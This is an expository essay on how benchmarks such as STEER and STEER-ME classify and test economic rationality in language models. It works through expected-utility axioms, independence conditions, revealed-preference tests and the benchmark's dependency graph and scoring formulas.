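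The farm only needs to know the prices and its own costs, but a phone company also has to predict how many phones its rival will make. Suppose two companies make identical phones that cost $20 each to produce, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number they make. If the rival makes q phones, a company earns the most by making (80 − q)/2, which is 40 phones if the rival makes none and 20 if the rival makes 40.

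This is why Raman and colleagues gave price takers a separate taxonomy. They say the literature on non-strategic decisions is even larger than the one STEER drew on. STEER-ME covers these decisions in five settings.

| Setting | Elements | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | 6 | Optimization; systems of equations; derivatives and homotheticity |
| 2. Consumption decisions | 22 | Properties of utility functions; deriving demand; comparative statics of demand; labour supply; dynamic consumption decisions |
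| 3. Production decisions | 16 | Properties of production functions; deriving factor demand; comparative statics with production; dynamic production decisions |
| 4. Non-strategic decisions among several agents | 10 | Consumer goods market aggregation; factor market aggregation; prices in static market equilibrium; comparative statics of equilibrium prices |
| 5. Evaluating equilibria and externalities | 10 | Welfare and decentralization; welfare analysis of market equilibrium |

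"Comparative statics" means working out how a result changes when something else does, such as how much less people buy after a price rise. Factors are inputs to production, such as labour and capital.

One small market shows how the settings build on each other. Suppose each of 100 consumers gains 10 − q dollars from the q-th unit of a good (treating units as divisible). They keep buying until the next unit is worth no more than the price p, so each buys 10 − p units. This result belongs to the setting on consumption. On the production side, each of 50 firms has a cost for one more unit equal to half the number of units it already makes, so each produces 2p units. In setting 4, the model adds up these quantities. Demand is 100(10 − p), supply is 50 × 2p, and the two are equal at a price of $5. In setting 5, the model works out how well off people are. Each consumer buys five units and gains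 $12.50 more than they pay, so the total consumer surplus is $1,250.

Separating the two kinds of decision makes it easier to see why a model fails. A model might work out supply and demand correctly but predict opponents badly, or play games well but forget to multiply one consumer's demand by the number of consumers. It is better to separate decisions by whether an agent's best choice depends on how it expects others to act than by the number of agents, which STEER used, since a competitive market has many agents but no strategy.

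STEER-ME includes an element on the deadweight loss of a monopoly, the value that society loses because a monopolist sells too little. Monopoly is a difficult case because a monopolist chooses its price, but the element fits because the model only calculates the loss and doesn't have to run the monopoly. Setting 5 resembles STEER's decisions on behalf of others, as both are about what is good for a group.

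The number of elements also depends on how finely the researchers divide the subject. There are separate elements for calculating how much of each good gives a consumer the most utility for a fixed budget, for finding the cheapest way to reach a given level of utility, and for recognizing that these two problems mirror each other. But a single element covers profit maximization with several quite different types of production function. An average over all elements therefore gives more weight to the topics that the researchers split up most.

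### Grouping by level

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on psychology and other fields as well as economics. It divides rationality into three levels and six domains. The individual level contains psychology, cognitive science, decision-making and economics. The interpersonal level contains game theory, and the societal level contains collective rationality. The paper also labels each aspect as theoretical if it concerns whether beliefs are reasonable, or practical if it concerns decisions.

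The same ability can end up in very different places in the two taxonomies.

| Ability or tendency | STEER | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Foundations | No group of its own |
| Using base rates to judge probabilities | Foundations, under Bayes' rule | Decision-making, as a bias to avoid |
| Ignoring sunk costs | One agent, biases without uncertainty | Economics, economic biases |
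| Loss aversion | One agent, risk-neutral expected utility | Economics, an aspect of its own |
| Second-price auctions | On behalf of others, choosing an auction for a seller | Game theory, bidding in the auction |
| Regulating emotions | None | Psychology |

Zhou and colleagues' grouping draws attention to how a model forms its beliefs. For example, they test for overconfidence by comparing a model's confidence with its performance. Raman and colleagues measure something similar in STEER, but as a way of scoring answers to any question, so their taxonomy doesn't include it. Zhou and colleagues' labels aren't always convincing, though. They classify base-rate neglect as practical, even though ignoring base rates is a mistake about what to believe.

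Some of their tests are questionnaires written for people, such as one on how much a person enjoys thinking. A model can easily claim to enjoy hard problems, but that claim is weak evidence of how it will make decisions. STEER's questions at least require the model to solve problems.

The societal level covers how well copies of a model do as a group, which STEER doesn't cover. In STEER's fourth setting, a single model makes or evaluates a decision for other people. Zhou and colleagues instead have several agents built on the same model play games with one another, and measure how close their payoffs come to the best possible total.

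The grouping changes what counts as rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. When the game is played once, Zhou and colleagues follow game theory and count defection as rational. At the societal level, the players repeat the game indefinitely, and the score rises when they cooperate. A rational agent could do well on both tests, because the threat of future retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile in the repeated game. But a model that always cooperates would do badly on the one-shot test and well on the repeated one, and averaging the two scores would obscure this difference. A low societal score also doesn't prove that any one player was irrational, since constant defection by both players is also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

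### What makes a good grouping

A good grouping should help someone who sees a low score work out what went wrong. The elements in a group should therefore tend to fail for the same reason and be judged by the same standard of rationality. It should also be clear where a new element belongs. If an element fits in two groups, the researchers should at least record the connection, so that nobody mistakes one weakness for two. Raman and colleagues partly do this in STEER by linking elements across groups in a dependency graph. Arithmetic and loss aversion are useful test cases because it isn't obvious where either belongs.

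Arithmetic isn't part of rationality as the axioms define it, and needing a calculator doesn't make a person irrational. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that language researchers had already studied most of the skills in Foundations, but they included these skills partly because the more advanced elements depend on them.

There is some evidence that testing arithmetic separately is worthwhile. In STEER-ME, Raman and colleagues compared economic questions that involve exponents with simpler, linear versions. Models that were relatively good at exponents tended to lose less accuracy on the harder versions, with a correlation of 0.774. This suggests that some apparent failures of economic reasoning are failures of calculation, though it doesn't prove that better arithmetic would fix the economic answers. Zhou and colleagues' taxonomy has no separate test of arithmetic, which makes the two kinds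 of failure harder to tell apart.

It is probably best to test arithmetic but leave it out of any overall rationality score. The Foundations group contains 14 of the 55 elements that the preprint defines, so in a simple average a model could get about a quarter of the marks without making any economic decisions. A developer who gives the model a calculator may not care about its arithmetic score.

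Loss aversion is harder to place. Suppose an agent gives each dollar lost twice the weight of a dollar gained and is offered an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. It values the gamble at ½ × 110 − ½ × 200 = −45 and turns it down. A risk-neutral agent would accept, because the gamble is worth $5 on average. But turning it down doesn't violate any of the four axioms if outcomes are defined as gains and losses, and an agent that is risk-averse but not loss-averse might also turn it down. A question like this tests risk neutrality, so it makes sense that Raman and colleagues put loss aversion in the module on risk-neutral expected utility.

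A test of description invariance would reveal an agent's bias against losses. First, the researcher gives the agent $100 and offers it an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. The agent declines and keeps the $100. In a separate conversation, the researcher offers a choice between $100 for certain and an even chance of $210 or nothing. This version describes no losses, so the agent values the gamble at $105 and takes it. Both choices lead to the same final amounts and differ only in their description.

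This pair of questions belongs with the biases, ideally near the endowment effect. Psychologists often attribute that effect to loss aversion, reasoning that owners experience selling as a loss. STEER puts the endowment effect and loss aversion in separate modules because a trade such as a wallet for a hat involves no risk.

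## How the axioms of choice depend on one another

Mathematical proofs connect some of the properties that STEER lists as separate elements. For example, an agent whose choices always maximize some utility function can't have circular preferences, however it makes those choices. Economists have also proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, some utility function accounts for them.

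### From axioms to a utility function

The simplest representation theorem is about a finite set of options without risk. A preference relation on such a set is complete and transitive if and only if some utility function represents it. It is easy to show that preferences represented by a utility function have both properties. They are complete because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other. They are transitive because if one number is at least as large as a second, and the second is at least as large as a third, then the first is at least as large as the third.

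For the other direction, we can score each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. Someone who prefers tennis to running, running to swimming and tennis to swimming gives tennis a score of 3, running 2 and swimming 1. These scores are a utility function. If A ≽ B, transitivity makes A at least as good as every option that B is at least as good as, so A's score can't be lower than B's. If the preferences went in a circle, all three activities would score 2, which would wrongly represent the person as indifferent between them.

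Expected utility over lotteries also requires continuity and mixture independence. Continuity guarantees that every outcome between the worst and the best is as good as some lottery between those two. For example, the square-root agent from the first section finds $5 for certain as good as a 22% chance of $100. Mixture independence then lets us replace the $5 with this equivalent wherever it appears. A lottery with a 50% chance of $5, a 10% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing is therefore as good as a 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.1 = 21% chance of $100. Every lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance is its expected utility.

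In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) verified the theorem with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Li states mixture independence in two parts: a strict preference between two lotteries carries over to their mixtures, and so does indifference. The version in the first section also includes the converse, from the mixtures to the original lotteries. Deriving the converse from Li's version requires completeness. If an agent found A's mixture at least as good as B's but didn't find A at least as good as B, completeness would mean that it strictly preferred B to A. It would then also strictly prefer B's mixture, which is a contradiction. The argument fails for an agent that can't compare A with B.

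Von Neumann and Morgenstern relied on mixture independence without listing it among their axioms. According to *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, Jacob Marschak, John Nash, Herman Rubin and Norman Dalkey recognized its importance in the late 1940s, and it first appeared in print in 1950.

### Agents that break one axiom

An agent can break transitivity and still satisfy the other three axioms, for example by preferring whichever of two laptops scores higher on at least two of three criteria.

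| Laptop | Price | Speed | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agent prefers A to B because of price and speed, B to C because of price and battery life, and C to A because of speed and battery life. It can compare any two laptops, so its preferences are complete. If it compares lotteries by their average scores, it also satisfies mixture independence, because mixing each of two lotteries with the same third one shrinks the gaps between their scores but never reverses them. Continuity also holds, because the averages change smoothly with the probabilities.

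An agent that puts safety strictly before money can violate continuity while satisfying the other axioms. It always picks the lottery with the lower chance of death and uses expected money only to break ties. This agent prefers $100 to $5 and $5 to death, but no gamble between $100 and death is as good to it as $5 without being better. Any chance of death, however small, makes the gamble worse than $5, and with no chance of death the gamble is a certain $100, which is better than $5. Such preferences are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next.

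Whether completeness can fail on its own depends on how one states continuity. An agent that can't compare any two different lotteries satisfies the other three axioms as the first section states them, but only trivially. Economists often use a stronger form of continuity, which has two parts. If an agent strictly prefers A to B, it still does after a small enough chance of any third lottery is mixed into either of them. And if a weak preference holds for a series of mixtures, it also holds for the mixture that they approach. Dubra proved in 2011 that transitivity, mixture independence and this stronger continuity together force an agent's preferences to be complete if it has at least one strict preference.

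For example, suppose a doctor prefers one treatment to another only if it is at least as good on both survival and pain, and better on one. Treatments A and B have the same survival rate, but A is less painful, so the doctor prefers A. If A carried a tiny extra chance of death, it would be worse on survival but still better on pain, and the doctor could no longer compare the two. The stronger continuity forbids this change. Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018) showed in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* that Dubra's result doesn't need mixture independence. With the stronger continuity, a weak form of transitivity is enough to guarantee both completeness and full transitivity.

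These results make it hard to test the axioms one by one, because no finite set of answers can refute continuity. Tak and colleagues test it by offering a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble between $30 and $10, and raising the chance of the $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A model passes if it switches from one option to the other only once. But an agent that refuses any risk of getting $10 violates continuity and still passes, because it switches once, at 100%. A model that switches back and forth sometimes prefers a lower chance of the better prize, which violates mixture independence if its preferences are complete and transitive. The test is still useful, but a low score isn't evidence that a model violates continuity in particular.

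### Why entailment is not a prerequisite

In STEER, Raman and colleagues make the element "maximize utility" depend on "transitivity". Maximizing utility entails having transitive preferences, but this doesn't show that an agent has to learn transitivity first. A short program that reads a list of salaries and returns the highest always makes transitive choices, even if its programmer never thought about transitivity.

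Entailment can also run in both directions, so it doesn't always show which condition is a prerequisite for the other. On a finite set, completeness and transitivity together entail that some utility function represents the preferences, and the existence of such a function entails both axioms.

The theorem also guarantees only that *some* utility function fits the agent's choices, whereas test questions usually specify one. An agent that always picks the worse-paid job has transitive preferences, but it would get every question about the highest salary wrong. An agent that picks the better-paid job 95% of the time, with random mistakes, would do far better on those questions but still choose in a circle for about 5% of sets of three jobs. Utility maximization guarantees transitivity only if the agent never makes a mistake, so the theorem doesn't establish how imperfect scores on the two should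 be related.

Finally, the entailment concerns an agent's own choices, whereas STEER's illustration for transitivity tests deduction from preferences stated in the question. An agent could maximize its own utility perfectly and still be bad at such deductions. One skill may still support another, but showing this requires evidence about how models solve problems.

### Four conditions called independence

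Economists use the word "independence" for several conditions that are easy to confuse.

| Condition | What changes | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture independence | Both lotteries are mixed with the same third lottery | The agent's ranking of the two |
| Menu independence | Another option joins the menu | The agent's ranking of the original options |
| Odds invariance | Another option joins the menu | The ratio of the original options' choice probabilities |
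| Arrow's condition | Voters change their minds about other options | The group's ranking of the two options |

Suppose a traveller prefers a beach holiday to a ski trip. To test mixture independence, we could add a 50% chance that the airline cancels whichever trip the traveller books, leaving them at home. The traveller still has two options and should still book the beach holiday. To test menu independence, we could add a city break as a third option. The traveller should still rank the beach holiday above the ski trip.

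People who make Allais's choices violate mixture independence, but they may still satisfy menu independence by never changing their preference between two options when a third is added. Conversely, an agent could maximize expected utility on every menu but be risk neutral with two options and risk averse with three. It would satisfy mixture independence within each menu but violate menu independence.

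The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms describe how options are ranked in pairs, and implicitly assume that the ranking is the same whatever else is on the menu. Menu independence is therefore a precondition for applying the theory to choices from larger menus.

Menu independence is also closely related to transitivity. Suppose an agent picks tennis over running, running over swimming, and swimming over tennis. When offered all three, suppose it picks tennis. It picks swimming when only swimming and tennis are available, so adding running has changed its choice. The same problem arises if it picks running or swimming from the three. An agent that always picks exactly one option and satisfies menu independence must therefore be transitive. The reverse isn't true, because an agent can choose consistently between pairs and still change its choice when a third option is added.

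Odds invariance, which the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, applies to agents whose choices are partly random. It requires the odds between two options to stay the same when another option is added. If a model picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, the odds are 3 to 2. If it then picks a new option C 10% of the time, it should pick A 54% of the time and B 36% of the time. Picking A 50% of the time and B 40% of the time would violate odds invariance, even though the model still picks A more often than B.

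Odds invariance is a demanding condition, and it isn't always sensible. Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a blue bus. If the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical, the bus passengers will probably split between the two buses, while the drivers keep driving. The odds of driving rather than taking the blue bus then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, although nobody has been irrational. Buchanan and Foster, who found that language models often violate odds invariance, avoid this objection by adding only options that are clearly worse than both of the original ones.

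Arrow's condition, from the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting, applies to groups. *Irrelevant Alternatives and Social Welfare* (Osborne, 1976) divides it into three requirements. A group's ranking of a set of options should depend only on its members' tastes, only on the order in which they rank the options, and not on any options outside the set.

The Borda count violates the last requirement. In the election from the previous section, three voters ranked A first, B second and C third, and two ranked B first, C second and A third, so B beat A by 7 points to 6. If the two voters move C to last place, below A, then A beats B by 8 points to 7, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B. All three candidates were on the ballot both times, so this isn't a change of menu. Arrow added to the confusion by illustrating his condition with an election in which a candidate dies,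 which does change the menu.

### STEER's two independence elements

STEER has elements called "Independence" and "Independence over Lotteries". Raman and colleagues present both as axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, but the definitions describe menu independence, meaning that "introducing a third option C" (or a third lottery) does not change the agent's preference between A and B.

The example for lotteries confirms this. The model chooses between a beach trip with an 80% chance of sun and a ski trip with a 45% chance of good snow. It then learns of another beach trip, with a 67% chance of sun, and chooses again. The new trip is added as an extra option, not mixed into the original two. A model could therefore get full marks on both elements and still make Allais's choices every time.

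This is a serious gap, because mixture independence is the axiom that people most famously violate and that many rival theories of choice drop. Tak and colleagues test it, but their sample question is too easy. One option offers a 67% chance of $30, the other offers a 67% chance of $20, and both pay $10 otherwise. The model is also told to maximize its monetary gain. Anyone who likes money would prefer the $30 option, whatever their attitude to risk, so even someone who makes Allais's choices would pass.

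### The certainty effect

Mixture independence does enter STEER through another element, "Avoidance of the Certainty Effect". The illustration consists of two choices:

- Option A is $30 for certain, and option B is an 80% chance of $45.
- Option C is a 25% chance of $30, and option D is a 20% chance of $45.

C is a 25% chance of getting A, and D is a 25% chance of getting B, since a quarter of 80% is 20%. In both cases the other 75% is a chance of nothing. The second choice therefore mixes both options from the first with the same third lottery, in the same proportion. A person's preference between C and D should match their preference between A and B.

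Many people choose a certain $30 (A) over an 80% chance of $45, but a 20% chance of $45 (D) over a 25% chance of $30. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), 78% of respondents made the first choice, and 58% of another group made the second.

Risk aversion can't explain this. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), whom Raman and colleagues cite for the certainty effect, point out that a risk-averse person values a gain of $800 more than 80% as much as a gain of $1,000. Risk aversion can therefore justify choosing A, if u(30) > 0.8 × u(45), with u(0) = 0. But dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(45), so the same agent should choose C.

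To choose A and D, an agent has to treat certainty as special. Suppose it values a chance p of winning x dollars at x × p/(3 − 2p), which weights a certain gain fully and any uncertain gain by less than its probability. It values A at 30, B at about 25.7, C at 3 and D at about 3.5, so it chooses A and D. One can extend this rule to lotteries with several prizes while keeping completeness, transitivity and continuity, so the agent breaks only mixture independence.

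Which answers count as correct depends on the answer key. If the key tests only for consistency, a model can pass by choosing A with C or B with D. If the key requires risk neutrality, only B with D is correct, because B is worth $36 on average against $30 for A, and D is worth $9 against $7.50 for C. The square-root agent chooses A, since √30 (about 5.48) is greater than 0.8 × √45 (about 5.37), and it also chooses C. Its choices are consistent, but it would fail under the risk-neutral key. A model that guesses at random would pass half the time under the consistency key and a quarter of the time under the risk-neutral key.

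STEER defines this element as requiring consistency, but its default answer key assumes risk neutrality. When GPT-4 Turbo explained its reasoning first, its score on the element rose from 0.08 to 0.51, where 0 is the level of random guessing. The model may have become more consistent or just started to calculate expected values.

The same experiment also reveals a hidden assumption in the theory. Tversky and Kahneman gave a third group a two-stage game that had a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. Otherwise, players would get either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, and they had to choose between these before the game began. The overall probabilities are the same as in C and D, but 74% chose the $30, almost as many as in the choice between A and B.

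People's choices therefore respected mixture independence when they could see the mixing happen, but changed when the experimenters multiplied out the probabilities. The theory treats the two descriptions as the same lottery. Li, for example, defines a lottery as a list of probabilities for the final outcomes, so the number of stages can't matter. A test of mixture independence on a language model should include both versions, because a model that answers them differently is responding to how the lottery is described and may not be violating the axiom itself.

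### Testing with a finite number of answers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about an agent that ranks every pair of lotteries, but a tester has only a finite number of answers. Andrews therefore proposes testing language models with three representation theorems, two of which economists devised for finite data on purchases. In each case, the model's answers pass the test if and only if the object in the third column exists.

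| Theorem | What the model does | What must exist |
|---|---|---|
| De Finetti | States probabilities for related events | A probability distribution that fits all of them |
| Afriat | Spends budgets on goods at various prices | A utility function that every purchase maximizes |
| Echenique and Saito | Spends budgets on assets that pay out in different circumstances | A probability distribution and a utility function that together explain every purchase |

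None of these tests needs an answer key. Each also comes with a penalty, which measures how far the answers are from being consistent.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to both rain and no rain tomorrow. If it acts on these numbers, it will treat 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell it both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one will pay out, so the model loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Each ticket's stake is its $1 payout, so the total stake is $2 and the penalty, which is the loss per unit staked, is 0.1. Bruno de Finetti proved that a guaranteed loss of this kind is possible if and only if no probability distribution fits the stated numbers.

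Checking one rule of probability at a time can miss such a loss. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to each of the three results of a football match (home win, draw and away win) and 0.6 to each result not happening. Each pair of probabilities adds up to 1, so the model passes any test of the complement rule, which is one of STEER's elements. But the probabilities of the three results add up to 1.2, so a bookmaker can sell the model a ticket on each result for $0.40, collecting $1.20 in total, when only the winning ticket pays $1.

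**Purchases.** Suppose apples cost $1 a kilo and pears cost $2, and an agent spends $10 on 2 kilos of apples and 4 of pears. Later, apples cost $2 and pears $1, and it spends $10 on 4 kilos of apples and 2 of pears. At the first prices, the later basket would have cost only $8, so the agent seems to prefer the earlier one. At the later prices, the earlier basket would have cost only $8, so the agent seems to prefer the later one.

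These purchases violate the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. Under this axiom, if an agent's choices show that it prefers one basket to another, directly or through a chain of other baskets, it must not buy the other basket when the preferred one is strictly cheaper. Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy the axiom if and only if they maximize some utility function that increases with the amount of each good.

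Afriat's efficiency index measures the violation by how far the budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. If we count a basket as affordable only when it costs less than 80% of what the agent spent, neither $8 basket counts, so the index is 0.8 and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Andrews notes that economists dispute whether such a penalty can be read as the share of its money the agent wasted. The index can equal 1 despite a violation if some alternative cost exactly as much as the agent spent. A tester can avoid such ties by drawing the prices at random.

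A violation may show up only when we look at several purchases together. In the next example, the agent has $2 a day and buys one drink.

| Day | Coffee | Tea | Juice | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | $3 | Coffee |
| Tuesday | $3 | $2 | $1 | Tea |
| Wednesday | $1 | $3 | $2 | Juice |

On Monday the agent buys coffee although tea is cheaper, on Tuesday it buys tea although juice is cheaper, and on Wednesday it buys juice although coffee is cheaper. Its preferences form a cycle, but any two of these choices are consistent with each other. On Tuesday, for instance, it couldn't afford the coffee it had preferred to tea.

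This matters for the most encouraging result that Andrews cites. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's purchases had an average efficiency index above 0.997 in every area they tested, better than people's. But they used only two goods at a time. With two goods, any violation shows up in some pair of purchases, so circles like the one with the drinks can't arise without such a pair. That made these tests easier to pass than tests with many goods would be.

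A model could state coherent probabilities and make consistent purchases, yet fail to act on its beliefs. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito test whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function could explain all of an agent's choices, such as how much it buys of an asset that pays $1 if tomorrow is rainy and of another that pays $1 if it is dry.

| Purchase | Price of rain asset | Price of dry asset | Rain assets bought | Dry assets bought | Total cost |
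|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 | 6 | 4 | $10 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 | 5 | $12 |

These purchases pass Afriat's test. The agent could have afforded the second combination when it bought the first, but the first would have cost $14 at the later prices, and the agent then had only $12.

The two purchases fail Echenique and Saito's test because no single belief about the weather explains both, assuming the agent isn't risk seeking. In the first, the prices are equal and the agent buys more rain assets, so it must think rain is at least as likely as dry weather. In the second, dry assets cost twice as much as rain assets and the agent still buys more dry assets, so it must think dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain.

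The penalty works like Afriat's, except that it shrinks the payoffs the test compares. The contradiction depends on 6 being greater than 4 and 5 greater than 2. Multiplying the larger number in each comparison by two-thirds reduces 6 to 4, so the first comparison no longer holds. The index is therefore two-thirds and the penalty is one-third.

This is the strictest of the three tests, and an agent can fail it for good reasons. The theorem assumes that the agent isn't risk seeking, needs money equally in all circumstances, and isn't averse to unknown odds. A farmer who needs money more in a drought could therefore fail. Andrews describes extensions that allow for such agents, and reports that nobody seems to have tried the original test on a language model yet.

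### What a pass rules out

If a model passes one of these tests, no further analysis of the same answers can show that it violated the standard being tested, because the theorem guarantees that a suitable probability distribution or utility function exists. New answers could still reveal a violation. A pass is also weak evidence if the model had little opportunity to fail. For example, a single purchase always passes Afriat's test, because a violation requires at least two purchases.

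A list of separate checks offers no such guarantee. It may leave out an axiom, as STEER's independence elements do, or examine too few answers at once. Buchanan and Foster check transitivity on sets of three options. This is enough if a tester has asked about every pair and there are no ties, because any longer circle then contains a circle of three. But suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and was never asked to compare A with C or B with D. These answers form a circle, but the check misses it because no set of three options has had all its pairs compared.

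Another problem arises when each check uses different questions. Tak and colleagues test transitivity partly with moral dilemmas, where the model may apply any values, but they test mixture independence by telling it to maximize money. A model could pass both checks because its moral preferences are stable and it can follow instructions about money. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only if a single preference relation satisfies all four axioms, so passing each check separately doesn't show that the model maximizes expected utility.

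Separate checks are still better for finding out what went wrong, because an efficiency index of 0.8 could come from unstable preferences or from a mistake in adding up the cost of a basket.

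## The dependency graph between elements

Raman and colleagues link STEER's elements in a dependency graph, with arrows from each element to the simpler elements it requires. For example, playing a best response in a game requires maximizing utility, which in turn requires maximizing a function and computing an expectation. Raman and colleagues based these links on what they think each task involves, not on data about how models perform.

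If a model fails an advanced element, a developer can follow the graph's arrows back to look for the missing skill. If a model does well on an advanced element but badly on its prerequisites, its success may be fragile. How reliable these inferences are depends on what the arrows mean.

### The prerequisites of iterated removal

The preprint shows one part of the graph, for the iterated removal of dominated strategies in games with two players and two actions each. A player using this method removes any action that is worse than another no matter what the opponent does, then checks whether the smaller game has more actions to remove.

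Iterated removal of dominated strategies has four direct prerequisites: reading a payoff matrix, passing a first-order false belief task (such as the one about Sam's ball), playing a best response, and finding dominated strategies. Finding dominated strategies in turn requires transitivity and menu independence (ignoring irrelevant options). Raman and colleagues include both as tests of whether a model can rank payoffs.

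A small game shows where each skill is needed. A bakery and a café on the same street are deciding whether to open on Sundays. The first number in each cell is the bakery's profit and the second is the café's.

| | Café opens | Café stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery opens** | $400, $300 | $200, $0 |
| **Bakery stays closed** | $0, −$100 | $0, $0 |

A model advising the café first has to read the matrix and work out which payoffs are the café's. Opening earns the café $300 if the bakery attracts customers to the street but loses it $100 if the bakery is closed, so neither of the café's actions is always better.

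The model therefore has to look at the game from the bakery's side. The bakery earns nothing by staying closed, but by opening it earns $400 if the café opens and $200 if the café stays closed. Staying closed is a dominated strategy for the bakery, so the model crosses out the bottom row. In the remaining row, the café's best response is to open and earn $300.

This solution uses three of the four direct prerequisites. The fourth, understanding false beliefs, is less closely connected because nobody in the game believes anything false. The model needs to understand that the bakery pursues its own profit, but it doesn't need to predict actions based on a false belief, such as Sam looking for his ball in the wrong place.

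Transitivity and menu independence are not needed here, because both concern three or more options and every step compares two numbers. They would matter if each business had more actions. For example, if opening all day beats opening for the morning, and opening for the morning beats staying closed, transitivity lets the model skip comparing opening all day with staying closed. These two arrows make sense for larger games, but Raman and colleagues drew them for games with two actions.

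### What an arrow can mean

An arrow in the graph can stand for at least four different relations.

One is logical entailment, such as the link from maximizing utility to transitivity in the previous section.

One element can also depend on another as a step in a calculation. To find the option with the highest expected utility, for example, a model usually computes each option's expected utility and then compares the results. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), an arrow from one step to another means only that the first step's output is part of the second step's input.

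Some arrows depend on the format of the question. A model needs to read a payoff matrix only if the question contains one, and STEER also describes some games in words. When there is a matrix, misreading it can lead to a wrong answer even if the rest of the reasoning is correct. STEER's illustration of iterated removal asks the column player which action to avoid, and puts that player's payoffs first in each cell, the reverse of the usual order. The table that fits this question has three actions, K, L and M. The column player should avoid L, because M has a higher payoff in every row (11 against 5, 15 against 6, and 17 against 9). A model that understood dominance but assumed the usual order would compare the wrong numbers and avoid M, because L would seem to have the higher payoff in every row.

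Finally, an arrow can reflect the order in which people usually teach a subject. Raman and colleagues make iterated removal a prerequisite for finding a pure Nash equilibrium, in which nobody randomizes. Many courses teach dominance first, but a model can find an equilibrium without removing anything, by looking for a cell where no player would gain by switching. The earlier game with two drivers has two pure equilibria and no dominated strategies to remove.

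*Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026) tests models' advice to learners about what to study next. Because teaching order varies between courses, it judges the advice against a given curriculum rather than a single universal sequence.

| Element | Prerequisite | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing utility | Transitivity | Entailment |
| Maximizing utility | Computing an expectation | Step in a calculation, if outcomes are uncertain |
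| Best response | Maximizing utility | Step in a calculation |
| Iterated removal | Finding dominated strategies | Step in a calculation |
| Iterated removal | Reading a payoff matrix | Format of the question |
| Iterated removal | First-order false belief | None of the four exactly |
| Pure Nash equilibrium | Iterated removal | Order of teaching |

This classification is debatable, but the differences matter when a model fails a prerequisite. If the prerequisite is a step in the calculation, the model should struggle with the advanced element unless it has another method. If the problem is the format, the developer can rewrite the question. If the arrow only reflects the order of teaching, the developer may learn very little from the failure. Raman and colleagues treat all the arrows alike, so a reader must work out which inference each one supports.

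### Normalized accuracy

To compare an element with its prerequisites, Raman and colleagues need a common scale. Someone who guesses at random gets 50% on questions with two options but only 25% on questions with four. They therefore use normalized accuracy, which gives random guessing a score of zero. If a is the model's accuracy and r is the accuracy of random guessing, the preprint defines it as

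(a − r) / r

and adds that the result lies between −1 and 1. This is true if every question has two options. With four options, a perfect model would score (1 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 3.

Dividing by 1 − r instead would give a perfect model a score of 1 however many options there are. Raman and colleagues describe GPT-4 Turbo's overall score of 0.33 as closing a third of the gap between random guessing and perfect answers, so they probably did this, at least for scores above chance. But with four options, a model that got everything wrong would score only −0.25 / 0.75, or about −0.33. Using the whole range from −1 to 1 would require dividing by 1 − r above chance and by r below it.

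The choice of formula can change a score a lot. A model that gets half of a set of four-option questions right scores 1 if we divide by r and 0.33 if we divide by 1 − r.

The published averages are also puzzling. GPT-4 Turbo answered 63.61% of questions correctly and Llama-2 70b only 41.73%, but their normalized accuracies were 0.3302 and 0.2897. Both formulas divide by a number smaller than 1, so they should widen the gap of about 0.22 between the models, yet it shrinks to about 0.04. Perhaps Llama-2 was far ahead on a few elements, or the two averages weight the elements differently. Either way, it is risky to draw conclusions from small differences in normalized accuracy.

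### Dependency robustness

Raman and colleagues measure how far a model's success on an element exceeds its success on the prerequisites, and call this dependency robustness. Writing g for normalized accuracy, the value for an element s is

R(s) = Σ (g(s) − g(x))

where the sum runs over every prerequisite x, direct or indirect, with a lower score than s.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.067 on iterated removal and −0.121 on best response, so best response contributes 0.067 − (−0.121) = 0.188 to the sum. A prerequisite with a score above 0.067 would contribute nothing.

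The name is misleading, because a larger value means that the model is *less* robust. A model can also get a good value by performing poorly. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored −0.073 on iterated removal and −0.214 on best response, a gap of only 0.141. By this measure it looks more robust than GPT-4 Turbo, although it was worse at both elements. A model that did worse on iterated removal than on every prerequisite would get zero, the best possible value.

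The sum also grows with the number of prerequisites. If a model scores 0.1 lower on each prerequisite than on the element, the sum is 0.2 for an element with two prerequisites and 0.6 for an element with six. Researchers could raise the sum by splitting one prerequisite into two, without changing the model.

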